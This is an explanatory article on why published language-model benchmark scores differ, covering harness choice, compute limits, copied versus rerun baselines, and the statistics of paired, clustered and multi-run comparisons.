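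Tools also change what a test measures. OpenAI warns readers not to compare the AIME scores of models that have tools to those of models that don't. For agents, the harness supplies the tools, so the harness has to match too.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which only the harness changed. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, its developer's own product. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the 4.9-point spread among six leading models under the standard harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue from such cases that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable models.

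Other results suggest that the harness's effect on scores depends on the benchmark. *OfficePrism* (2026) tested ten models on office tasks with five harnesses each. The typical gap between a model's best and worst harness was 8.6 points, and the largest was 15.4. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), where agents arrange scattered information into an outline, seven of nine models varied by at most 2.3 points across harnesses, while the models' average scores spanned 27.2 points. The studies disagree partly because they compare different models. Leading models have similar scores almost by definition, so a difference of a few points between harnesses looks large relative to the gaps between those models.

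Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. Evaluators can run every model in one disclosed harness, or run every model in several harnesses and report how much of the variation comes from each. A ranking from one harness holds only for that harness. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard lists the harness beside each model, and the top three, at 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2% on 1 September 2026, all used Mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have reached its ceiling.

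Harnesses also change over time. When Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench harness in February 2026, scores rose significantly. Epoch AI gave the new setup a new version number, retested the main models and removed the older results from the default graph.

### Compute and time limits

An agent that writes and runs programs needs memory and processor time, and the evaluator decides how much it gets. In 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 agent tasks with recommended memory and processing power for each. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that their scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing for reasons mostly unrelated to the model.

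They traced the difference to how each system enforced resource limits. Each task runs in a *container*, an isolated environment with its own resources. Their system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed short overruns. They then ran the same Claude model and harness under six resource settings, from strict enforcement (1×) to no limit.

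| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Effect on the share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| From 1× to 3× | fell from 5.8% to 2.1% | within noise (p = 0.40) |
| From 3× to no limit | fell from 2.1% to 0.5% | rose by almost 4 points |
| From 1× to no limit | fell from 5.8% to 0.5% | rose by 6 points (p < 0.01) |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. Most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway, so the score hardly changed. Beyond that, extra resources let the agent solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before. One task, for example, requires fitting a statistical model. Some agents begin by installing a large set of data-analysis libraries, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation. An agent that writes the mathematics from scratch succeeds under a tight or a generous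 limit. The resource setting therefore affects both the scores and which kind of agent does well.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Scores on 227 problems rose by 1.54 points with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic advises benchmark designers to specify a guaranteed amount and a separate upper limit for each task, close enough that scores at the two differ only by noise. It advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard leads below 3 points until they know that the resource settings matched. The 3-point threshold is a rule of thumb for this kind of benchmark, because six points on 89 tasks is about five tasks and the experiment used one company's models.

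The service that runs a model can affect its score as much as the machine that runs its programs. Epoch AI sent the same GPQA Diamond questions to the same open-weight models through different companies. Some services returned empty or shortened answers, some refused requests when traffic was heavy, and one ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. Epoch counted errors as wrong answers in this test, though it normally avoids doing so in its published scores.

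### Where scores agree anyway

Despite these differences, published scores agree quite well on some benchmarks. The main programs for running GPQA Diamond differ in prompt wording, in whether they tell the model to think step by step, and in default temperature (0, 0.5 or 1.0). Epoch AI nevertheless found that developers' own scores matched its independent runs when it compared the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mistral had published no score, so Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

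The published scores differed from Epoch's by −2.7 to +2.8 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Six of the eight were higher than Epoch's, but the average difference was only 0.7 points. This is good evidence against widespread exaggeration, but weaker evidence that the scores are interchangeable. Epoch's standard errors were 2.0 to 3.2 points, so the test could only have detected a gap in any one model if it was at least about 4 to 6 points.

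Mai and Liang ran 25 models on MMLU through HELM, using nearly uniform prompts, and compared the results with the developers' published scores. The median difference was 1.2 points and the largest was 5.0. All eight closed models scored lower on HELM than their developers had reported, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. Of the 17 open-weight models, 16 scored within 1.8 points of the published figure, some higher and some lower. Outsiders can run the same open-weight model that its developers tested, but they can only reach closed models through the public service. The published scores for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 came from private versions, and Claude needed a modified prompt.

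Several features make a benchmark robust to differences in setup, most importantly a short answer that a program can't easily misread. *dQwen3.5* (2026) compared its team's scores for earlier models with the published scores on 18 evaluations and found a median difference of about 2 points. The differences on MMLU were between 0 and 2 points. On two coding tests, where the grader has to extract the code from a longer response and run it, some individual models' scores differed from the published ones by about 13 points.

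The effect of the extraction rule also depends on the model. Changing the rule moved GPT‑4o's score by 8 points but hardly affected GPT‑4.1, probably because newer models often follow a requested format more reliably. In the cybersecurity audit, different extraction rules moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median effect was 1.3. In most of the extreme cases, a program read almost none of a model's answers, which usually shows up as a very low score or a high share of unreadable responses. Shifts of one to three points don't produce these signs, but they are large enough to reverse most claimed gains.

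Benchmark scores depend more on the setup when a task takes many steps, because the harness, the memory limit and the service can affect each step. Epoch found that changing the harness moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT‑5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. On GPQA Diamond, one model scored between 74% and 80% as the prompt and temperature varied, a spread that could arise by chance with 198 questions. Other settings, such as the order of the answer options, can still affect GPQA Diamond scores.

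### Evaluation Cards

Checking all ten items by hand for every score in a table is slow, but part of the work can be automated. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects published results from leaderboards, evaluation packages and developers' reports. It holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The system identifies each score by its benchmark, subset and metric, so it doesn't compare an overall MATH score with one for algebra alone.

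The system attaches four signals to the results: whether the report gives the settings needed to repeat the evaluation, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and whether different reports agree. For the last signal, it compares reports of the same model on the same metric. If their scores differ by more than 5% of the scale, it flags them and lists the settings that differ, such as temperature or the number of examples in the prompt.

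Of the 181 groups of results in which more than one organization had reported the same metric, 94 (51.9%) differed by more than the threshold, but these groups are a tiny and possibly unusual part of the collection. Among pairs of model and benchmark with more than one reporting party, 7.2% showed such a difference. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one of the basic settings that could explain a difference. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders' reports contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers' reports contained none.

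Reuel and colleagues note that the 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark and ignores sampling variance. On a 30-question mathematics test where single runs have an SD of 5 points, two runs of the same model under identical settings would differ by more than 5 points about half the time, so many flags would be false alarms. On MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 questions, the rule misses real differences. GPT-4's reported 86.4% and HELM's 82.4% differ by more than 500 questions, yet the rule would not flag them, or any of the other 24 models that Mai and Liang compared. A threshold based on each score's standard error would avoid both problems, but published reports often omit the number of questions or runs needed to calculate one. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party has published a score, so the system has nothing to compare.

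## Copying a published baseline score or running the baseline again

B's developers can fill A's row in their table by copying the published 71.3% or by running A themselves and reporting the result.

Copying the published score of baseline A takes almost no work. It also gives A the benefit of tuning by its developers, who knew the method best and wanted it to do well. But the copied score depends on a prompt, an answer-extraction rule and other conditions that A's paper may not describe. Rerunning A puts it under the same conditions as the new method, B, and shows how much A's score varies from run to run. However, B's developers then have to tune A, and even with equal tuning budgets they know B better and gain nothing if A improves.

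Published and rerun baseline scores can be used to check each other. A team with the resources to rerun the baseline should do so, compare the result with the published score, and report both wherever they differ.

### How copying spread

Developers of open-weight language models copy baseline scores more often than they rerun the baselines. In Türkoğlu's sample of 40 reports, 22 copied scores and 8 reran the rival models. The Mistral 7B report, one of the eight, states that its developers ran every comparison model through their own evaluation program. Copying is sometimes the only option because outsiders can't run every model.

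For *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) read 769 papers from the field's main conferences between 2010 and 2020. Copying published scores was rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of papers did it in 2019 and 2020.

For the papers that copied scores, the researchers also checked whether the compared systems used the same training, development and test data, processed in the same way. In 2019 and 2020, 38.5% of all papers, and nearly all of those that copied scores, claimed that one method was better than another while comparing systems with different data.

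Small differences in data can change a score substantially. Marie and colleagues trained an English-to-German system several times, changing only the length limit for training sentences. Lowering the limit from 120 to 60 tokens cut the BLEU score from 30.9 to 26.6. Many teams apply such a limit, but few mention it. The training and test conditions behind a copied score are therefore unknown, and a paper about a new training method needs both to match. The scoring step adds further differences in BLEU, which Post measured.

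In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers (17.4%) had several problems at once. They relied on BLEU alone, copied some of the scores, did not use the standard scoring program SacreBLEU, ran no significance test and compared systems with different data.

Marie and colleagues conclude that authors should avoid comparisons with copied scores. Where that is impossible, they would allow only copied scores computed with a tool that guarantees identical calculation. This rule is reasonable for translation systems that a university group can retrain. For large language models, it would leave most tables nearly empty, so papers need a way to label copied scores.

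### Naming the source of every copied score

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Amazon researchers, is a good example of how to present copied and rerun scores together. It describes how the team trained an open language model and compares it with nine others in a 20-row table. The team ran Rufus-Air and three of its rivals in one harness. The scores of the other six models come from public sources and appear in separate columns. Bold type marks the best of the four models that the team ran, so the copied scores don't affect which result is bolded.

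An appendix names the source of every copied cell. Colours show whether it came from the model's own developer, from another developer's report or from a leaderboard. The team followed four rules:

- Take the number from the model's own documentation first.
- If it isn't there, use another developer's report or a leaderboard, and prefer a source that tested several models in one harness.
- Let the benchmark owner's leaderboard override other sources.
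- Leave out any number whose benchmark version doesn't match or isn't stated, even if the model's developer published it.

The appendix also shows why the source matters, because one model can have several published scores on one benchmark.

| Model | Benchmark | Published scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | AIME 2025, 30 competition problems | 92.9 (Red Hat AI), 90.4 (NVIDIA), 89.5 (Li Auto) |
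| GPT-OSS-120B | MultiChallenge, long conversations | 58.3 (NVIDIA), 45.3 (benchmark owner) |
| Mistral Small 4 | LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 63.6 (developer, version not stated), 57.9 (Zyphra, matching version) |

The scores in the first row differ by about one problem in 30, which could be chance. The 13-point gap in the second row is harder to attribute to chance. The benchmark's owner changed the judge and 54 of the questions in February 2026, which may explain part of it. A team could make its own model look better by picking the lowest baseline score in each row, without printing any false numbers. Naming the source of each score doesn't prevent this, but it lets readers see which score the team chose.

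Labels do not make scores comparable either. One of the benchmarks, Tau2-Bench, tests customer-service agents with customers simulated by another language model. When the Rufus-Air team changed the customer model, one agent's score on retail tasks rose from 57.0% to 80.7%. The sources of the copied Tau2-Bench scores used other customer models or did not name them. The team describes its table as a comparison with publicly reported results, not one under a common setup.

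For the three rivals that the team reran, the table gives only the rerun scores, so readers have to look up the scores their developers reported. Printing both would have shown whether the team's harness was fair to the rivals.

Most papers need only a note under the table, not an appendix. B's developers could put a dagger beside the 71.3 and write: "† Copied from the original paper; one run, no spread reported."

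### Reruns that make a rival look weak

Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, found a case in which researchers had run a competing program badly. The paper covers programs that use the language model BERT to grade machine translations. Researchers judge these programs by how closely their grades correlate with human ratings, where a correlation of 1 is a perfect match. The developers of one program, BaryScore, had run an older one, MoverScore, on translation data from 2015 and 2016 and reported that BaryScore did clearly better. Chen and colleagues then reran both programs.

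| Data | MoverScore, as BaryScore's developers reported it | MoverScore, rerun | BaryScore, as reported | BaryScore, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.704 | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.764 |
| 2016 | 0.657 | 0.720 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

The rerun reproduced BaryScore's reported scores to within 0.01. The scores reported for MoverScore had been about 0.06 too low, and correcting them removed almost all of BaryScore's lead. BaryScore's developers had reported the best result on every language pair, but in the rerun MoverScore did better on about half of them. Their paper gave none of the settings they had used for MoverScore except the choice of BERT model, so nobody can tell why its scores were too low.

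Reruns usually score lower than the original. Chen and colleagues cite a survey of 34 attempts to reproduce language-processing papers under the same conditions, in which only 14% of the values matched exactly and 59% were worse. This may be because authors publish their luckier runs, or because the people who repeat the work miss details that matter. Either way, a team that reruns a baseline can expect a lower score than the published one, which favours the team's own method.

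### Seven papers with low starting scores

In 2025, several widely read papers reported that reinforcement learning with very weak training signals greatly improved language models' performance on math problems. Reinforcement learning normally rewards a model for correct answers. One team trained on a single problem, while others rewarded the model for being confident or gave rewards at random.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven of these papers, each of which measured its gain from the model's score before training. In most of them, that starting score was far below the one that the model's developer or independent evaluators had published. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in those other evaluations.

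Chandak and colleagues suspect that the test setup distorts the scores. An unsuitable prompt, extraction rule, temperature or length limit can lower a model's score. Training can raise the score by teaching the model to write its answers in the right form, even if it has not become better at mathematics.

The clearest example comes from *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The next table compares their results with other scores for the same model before training. All three trained models used the default prompt.

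| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained, default prompt (the paper's baseline) | 49.4 |
| Untrained, standardized evaluation by another group | 64.3 |
| Untrained, prompt of meaningless placeholder text | 68.8 |
| Trained with rewards for the answer's form only | 63.2 |
| Trained with random rewards | 70.8 |
| Trained with rewards for correct answers | 78.5 |

Random rewards raise the model's score to 70.8%. That is a gain of 21.4 points over a baseline of 49.4%, but 2.0 points over the 68.8% that another group reported for the untrained model. Training on the answer's form alone leaves the model slightly below that 68.8%.

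The higher scores for the untrained model are not automatically the right baseline. Chandak and colleagues compared numbers from different papers without running any models, so their critique also depends on copied scores. For instance, the 55.4% in Qwen's own report is for the full set of 5,000 test problems from which the 500 come. *Spurious Rewards*, a Graphcore Research blog post about the paper, corrects for the low baseline by taking about 15 points off every gain, which leaves roughly 5 points for random rewards and 15 for correct-answer rewards. The subtraction assumes that a better setup would raise the untrained model's score without changing the trained models' scores, which nobody had shown.

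As on MMLU, a change in scoring can affect models differently. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compares two grading programs on the same 500 problems, with 20 attempts at each. Under the standard grader, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 88.8% and the instruction-tuned version scored 78.0%, a gap of 10.8 points. Under the other grader, the base version fell to 85.2% and the tuned version rose to 84.4%, which reduced the gap to 0.8 points. Determining which version is better requires testing both under the same good setup.

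*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team's response, confirms that the untrained model is very sensitive to its prompt. The 68.8% comes from a placeholder-text prompt, which the team itself found raises the model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. The team maintains that its findings hold under several prompts and links to its code and models so others can check. Shao and colleagues' February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* and the ICML 2026 version both keep the gains of 21.4 points for random rewards and 29.1 points for correct-answer rewards.

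The low baseline is less of a problem for *Spurious Rewards* than for most of the other papers, because its main message is now a warning that large gains on Qwen models can come from random rewards and need not reflect real improvement. The conference version recommends testing new training methods on several model families and adding a random-reward run as a control. A low baseline is a much bigger problem for a paper that credits the same kind of gain to a new method.

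### Two ways to find out whether the baseline is too low

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported that training on one problem raised a small Qwen model's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. As a check that other papers could copy, they also trained the same model with a reward for any response from which the program could extract an answer, right or wrong. This alone added about 29 points, and rewarding correct answers added another 7.4. Most of the gain therefore came from the model learning to present its answers properly, and 7.4 points is the better estimate of what the correct answers taught it.

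The instruction-tuned version of the model, which already follows instructions, provides another check. Wang and colleagues gave it the same one-problem training, and its score rose from 73.4%, about where the other version had ended, to 74.6%.

They also found that their baseline depended on how the computer stored the model's numbers. The downloaded model scored 36.0%, but the copy that the training program saved before the first training step scored 39.6%, because the program stores each number with 32 bits instead of 16. The trained models went through that same program, so 39.6% is the fair baseline, and the gain is 34.0 points instead of 37.6. Wang and colleagues say this does not change their conclusions, and for a gain that large it doesn't. But a difference of 3.6 points is larger than most ordinary claimed gains, including B's.

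Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) also used the answer-form check in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. Their method rewards a model for being confident. On 30 competition problems, their main Qwen model scored 11.0% untrained, 15.6% with a reward for the answer's form and 27.0% with their method. On easier school problems, the scores were 90.6%, 91.3% and 91.1%, so their method did no better than the reward for form.

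The same paper has two weaker points. The researchers reran a rival method's published code with the batch size and number of training passes they used for their own method. This makes the conditions equal, but the rival may need different settings to do well, and the table has no published score to check the rerun against. The researchers also attribute the large gains on two Qwen mathematics models to starting scores at or near zero, but their table shows the larger model starting at 83.4% on MATH-500.

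### Does the rerun match the published score?

Suppose B's developers retrain A with three new seeds and get 70.4%, 71.0% and 70.1%. The mean is 70.5% and the SD is 0.46 points. The published score of 71.3% is 0.8 points above that mean, and they need to know whether the gap is just normal variation between runs.

A confidence interval for A's mean is the wrong tool, because the published score is a single run with its own scatter. The right tool is a *prediction interval*, which is meant to contain one further run. If single runs have variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of $n$ reruns has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The difference between that mean and a new run has variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/n$. With the SD estimated from the reruns, the 95% interval is

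$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\, s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}} .$$

For A, this is 70.5 ± 4.30 × 0.46 × 1.155, or 68.2 to 72.8. The published 71.3 is inside this range, so the three reruns give no reason to think something went wrong.

They also give little reason to think that everything went right. A published score of 72.5, which is higher than B's mean, would also have passed. The interval is wide because three runs give such a poor estimate of the SD. The next table shows its width for other numbers of reruns, assuming the SD stays at 0.46.

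| Reruns of A | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | ±7.1 points |
| 3 | ±2.3 |
| 5 | ±1.4 |
| 10 | ±1.1 |
| 20 | ±1.0 |
| Very many | ±0.9 |

Five reruns are much better than three, and more than ten add little. The interval can't shrink below ±0.9 because the published score comes from one noisy run.

The formula assumes normally distributed scores, but a cruder check doesn't. All three reruns scored below the published 71.3. If all four runs came from the same process, each would be equally likely to score highest, so the published run would have a one in four chance of doing so. With 19 reruns, that chance would be one in 20.

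Some details change the calculation:

- If the published score is a mean of $k$ runs, the 1 under the square root becomes $1/k$. For a published mean of five runs, A's interval would narrow to ±1.4 points.
- If the published score is the best of several runs, it should lie above the mean of the reruns, and the interval will too often suggest a mismatch.
- If A's developers released the trained model and B's developers only evaluate it again, the SD covers evaluation runs alone. When repeated evaluations always return the same score, the interval has no width, and any mismatch comes from a difference in the setup.

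The choice of baseline still affects the comparison even when this check passes. B leads the published A by 0.7 points and the rerun A by 1.5, so a reader who saw only the second number would think the improvement was about twice as large, although B hasn't changed. The complete table therefore needs an extra row to show both scores for A.

| Method | Accuracy (%, mean ± SD) | Runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
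| A, published | 71.3 | 1 | original paper, no spread reported |
| A, rerun | 70.5 ± 0.46 | 3 training seeds | B's developers, same harness as B |
| B | 72.0 ± 0.72 | 5 training seeds | B's developers |

An honest abstract would report both of B's gains, 0.7 points over the published score and 1.5 over a rerun. If B's mean had been 71.0, it would have scored above the rerun but below the published score, and its developers could not have claimed an improvement until they explained the difference between the two baseline scores.

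### When the scores do not match

If the published score falls outside the interval, or the gap is large enough to change the conclusion, the team should look for the cause before publishing anything.

1. Evaluate the model that A's developers released, if there is one, in the new harness. If it scores close to 71.3%, the evaluation is sound and the fault lies in the retraining. If it scores well below, the evaluation conditions differ.
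2. Read some of the answers that the program marked wrong. Correct answers in an unexpected form point to the prompt or the extraction rule.
3. Write to A's developers. When Chen and colleagues repeated the original MoverScore experiment, they matched five of seven values exactly, and the other two came out about 0.01 and 0.03 too low. MoverScore's developers told them that they had processed the text differently for those two language pairs. Nobody could have learned this from the paper or the code.
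4. Tune A with the same budget as B, and include A's published settings among the candidates.
5. If a gap remains, print both scores, describe what the team tried, and base the claim on the higher one.

Reruns sometimes score higher than the published result, as MoverScore did, and then the rerun is the baseline to beat. Taking the higher score may be slightly unfair to B if A's published run was lucky, but that is a smaller risk than crediting B with a gain that came from running A badly.

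An exact match with a published score proves only that the team repeated the same steps. In one of the four papers that Chen and colleagues studied, the developers compared their program's grades with the wrong column of a data file instead of the human ratings. This inflated the results by 5 points, and anyone who ran the same code on the same file would have got the same wrong number.

Chandak and colleagues ask authors to release the trained model and its individual answers along with the scores, which can save later teams much of this work. A later team can then apply its own extraction rule or grader to A's released answers without running A, although a different prompt or temperature would still require a new run.

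## Testing a gain when per-question results are available

If A's developers release their model's answers to all 1,000 questions, B's developers can see where the two models disagree. This usually gives a much more precise comparison than the overall scores of 72.0% and 71.3%.

Pairing results by question helps because a hard set of questions lowers both models' scores but hardly changes the gap between them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to exams. If student A gets 50% on this year's exam and student B gets 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both take the same exam, exam difficulty can't explain the gap.

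### The paired standard error

For round numbers, take a sixth run of B that gets exactly 720 questions right, the mean of the first five.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 653 | 60 |
| A wrong | 67 | 220 |

A alone is right on $a = 60$ questions, and B alone is right on $b = 67$. The other 873 questions contribute nothing to the gap.

Give each question a difference $d_i$, which is +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 otherwise. The differences add up to $b-a$, so their mean is $(b-a)/n$. Their squares add up to $a+b$, because +1 and −1 both have a square of 1. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Dividing it by $n$ and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap:

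$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(b-a)^2}{n}} .$$

With pairing, the standard error of the difference between A and B is √(127 − 0.049) / 1,000, or 1.13 points. Without pairing, it is √(1.43² + 1.42²), or 2.02 points. The 0.7-point gap is smaller than either standard error. Its 95% interval is −1.5 to 2.9 with pairing and −3.3 to 4.7 without. An unpaired comparison would need about 3,200 questions to reach the same standard error as the paired one.

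The totals 713 and 720 don't determine the paired standard error. If B had answered all of A's 713 questions correctly and seven more, $a$ would be 0, $b$ would be 7, and the standard error would be 0.26 points. The same 0.7-point gap would then be clear evidence that this model of B is better than this model of A.

*McNemar's test* uses the same two counts. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is like a coin toss. In 127 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 67 to 60 happens about 59% of the time, so the p-value is 0.59. The split would have to be at least 76 to 51, a lead of 2.5 points, for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

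Papers should print $a$ and $b$. *IRC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can recognize an entity from clues in a person's reminiscences, prints them for its main comparisons. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 35.06% to 41.11%, with 400 questions gained and 120 lost. The counts also let readers check the scores. In three of the four comparisons, the counts and accuracies imply a test of about 4,630 questions. The fourth, for a smaller model, has 275 questions gained and 150 lost, a net gain of 125, but its accuracies imply a net gain of about 165 on a test of that size. Either that comparison covered fewer questions or one of the figures is wrong.

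### Questions that come in groups

The paired formula assumes that questions are independent. On many benchmarks they aren't, because several questions share a passage, a template or a software project. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted a method from the social sciences to this problem. It adds up the deviations within each group $c$ before squaring them:

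$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2} .$$

If every group has one question, the formula gives the paired standard error. If the deviations within a group tend to have the same sign, they add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. The same formula works for one model's score, with its right-or-wrong marks in place of the differences. Miller used it this way to measure the effect of grouping on three benchmarks.

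| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading comprehension | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H, reading comprehension | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM, school mathematics in several languages | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

DROP's 9,622 questions give only about as much information as 1,040 independent ones. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a test set's 20,343 examples come from only 176 combinations of mouse and clip. In each example, the model must decide whether a particular mouse is visible in one second of video. Williams averaged the results within each combination and tested the 176 averages.

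Clustered formulas need a reasonable number of groups, and a team that evaluates on a small subset may not have them. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, a November 2026 paper, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of school mathematics problems from templates. One model's score on 100 problems had an SD of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the SD was 9.2 points. The usual approximation for this increase is a factor of

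$$\sqrt{1+(V-1)\rho},$$

where $V$ is the number of problems per source and $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a source are. On GSM-Symbolic, $\rho$ was 0.74, so extra variants of a template added little information. On SWE-bench Verified, where the sources are software projects, it was about 0.04. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random still raised the SD from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

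The standard method after an evaluation is to resample whole groups. With ten templates, Qiu's 95% intervals from this method contained the true score 85% of the time. Coverage fell to 53% with 40 tasks from two projects, and to 0% with a single project, because there was nothing to resample. Qiu instead estimates $\rho$ from other data, such as earlier systems' public results on the same benchmark, and widens the ordinary interval by the factor above. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. Three earlier submissions to SWE-bench were nearly as useful for planning as ten. However, Qiu tested only single scores. The differences between two models have their own $\rho$, which B's developers would have to estimate from earlier pairs of systems.

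### Several answers to each question

If the models' answers are partly random, evaluators can collect $K$ answers per question and average their scores before calculating the differences. Five answers to each of 1,000 questions still count as 1,000 questions, not 5,000. In an example by Miller, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance of one model's score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

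Wang measured how much this helps on real benchmarks, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. After pairing, randomness in the answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging removed much of the remaining noise. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, is a typical case for models that solve about half of them.

| Comparison on HumanEval | Gap needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
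|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2–4 |

Wang notes that training curves, which plot a model's score as training proceeds, leave out question-sampling error because they reuse the same questions. Two curves may be well separated because of the particular questions they share. The curves can be a reasonable guide when the randomness of the answers is the larger source of noise. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two models trained from the same starting point. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints.

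### From two models to two recipes

All these tests compare one trained copy of A with one trained copy of B. They can't support the broader claim, made in papers about training methods, that the recipe for B tends to produce better models than the recipe for A.

Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, tested a training recipe against itself. For each of seven text-labelling tasks, they trained the same network 100,000 times with different seeds, split the models into two groups and compared pairs across the groups as if they were rival methods. At the 5% level, about 5% of the pairs should have differed significantly, but between 10.7% and 34.5% did, depending on the task. When each side's model was the best of 50 runs, chosen on development data, the share was still between 9.4% and 29.1%.

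The significance test was not wrong, because many of those models really were better than their counterparts and would probably have done better on new sentences too. But the recipe can't explain the difference, because both groups had the same one.

To compare the two training recipes, B's developers need several runs of each. They have three reruns of A, with a mean of 70.5%, and five runs of B, with a mean of 72.0%. Counting only variation between training seeds, the standard error of the 1.5-point gap is √(0.46²/3 + 0.72²/5), or 0.42 points. With so few runs, a t-test gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.5 points. On these 1,000 questions, B's recipe is therefore better than A's recipe as B's developers ran it.

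A claim about new questions must also account for question-sampling error. If the models disagree as often as in the paired example, that error is about 1.13 points, and the combined standard error is √(0.42² + 1.13²), or 1.2 points. The interval then runs from −0.9 to 3.9 points. It is slightly too wide because the 1.13 already includes some of the randomness between runs, but B's advantage on new questions remains uncertain.

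A bootstrap can handle both sources without separate formulas. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which released many retrained copies of the language model BERT, proposes a version called the Multi-Bootstrap and provides a Python library for it. It covers the seeds for pretraining, the seeds for later training and the limited test set. For A and B, it would work roughly like this:

1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the test set, with repeats allowed.
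2. Draw three runs of A and five runs of B in the same way.
3. Average each method's results over the drawn runs and questions, and subtract.
4. Repeat several thousand times and report the middle 95% of the differences.

Using the same drawn questions for both methods keeps the comparison paired. Three runs of A are still too few for a reliable bootstrap. If A had only its published run, step 2 would draw the same run every time and leave out A's training variation.

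Another option is a statistical model with separate terms for method, question and seed. Williams describes the standard version, analysis of variance. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, argue for including several sources of randomness in the analysis instead of trying to eliminate them. Their approach also lets the size of the noise depend on the data, which matters if, for example, one method is unstable only on long inputs.

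### The probability of winning a fresh run

With enough runs, a significance test will detect even a gain too small to matter. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore propose estimating the probability that the new method beats the old one when both are run again. They run the methods in pairs, using the same data split and seeds within each pair, and estimate the probability as the share of pairs the new method wins. Resampling the pairs gives a confidence interval for this probability.

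Their rule accepts a gain if the interval for the new method's chance of winning has a lower end above 0.5 and an upper end above 0.75. The first condition rules out gains that chance could explain, and the second rules out gains too small to matter. They chose 0.75 because it separated noise from typical published improvements on all five of their tasks, and they say that each research community should set its own value. A lower threshold would also require more runs. Detecting a 75% chance of winning takes 29 runs per method if the false positive and false negative rates are both 5%, whereas detecting a 55% chance would take more than 700.

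If scores are normally distributed with equal SDs, a model that wins three runs in four has a mean about 0.95 SDs higher. At B's SD of 0.72, that is 0.69 points, so a true gain of 0.7 would only just qualify. Four of B's five runs beat the published 71.3, so B's estimated probability of winning is 0.8, but the bootstrap interval of 0.4 to 1.0 includes 0.5. B also wins all 15 pairings with A's three reruns, which gives an estimate of 1 and a bootstrap interval with no width. The paper recommends the method only for probabilities below 0.95.

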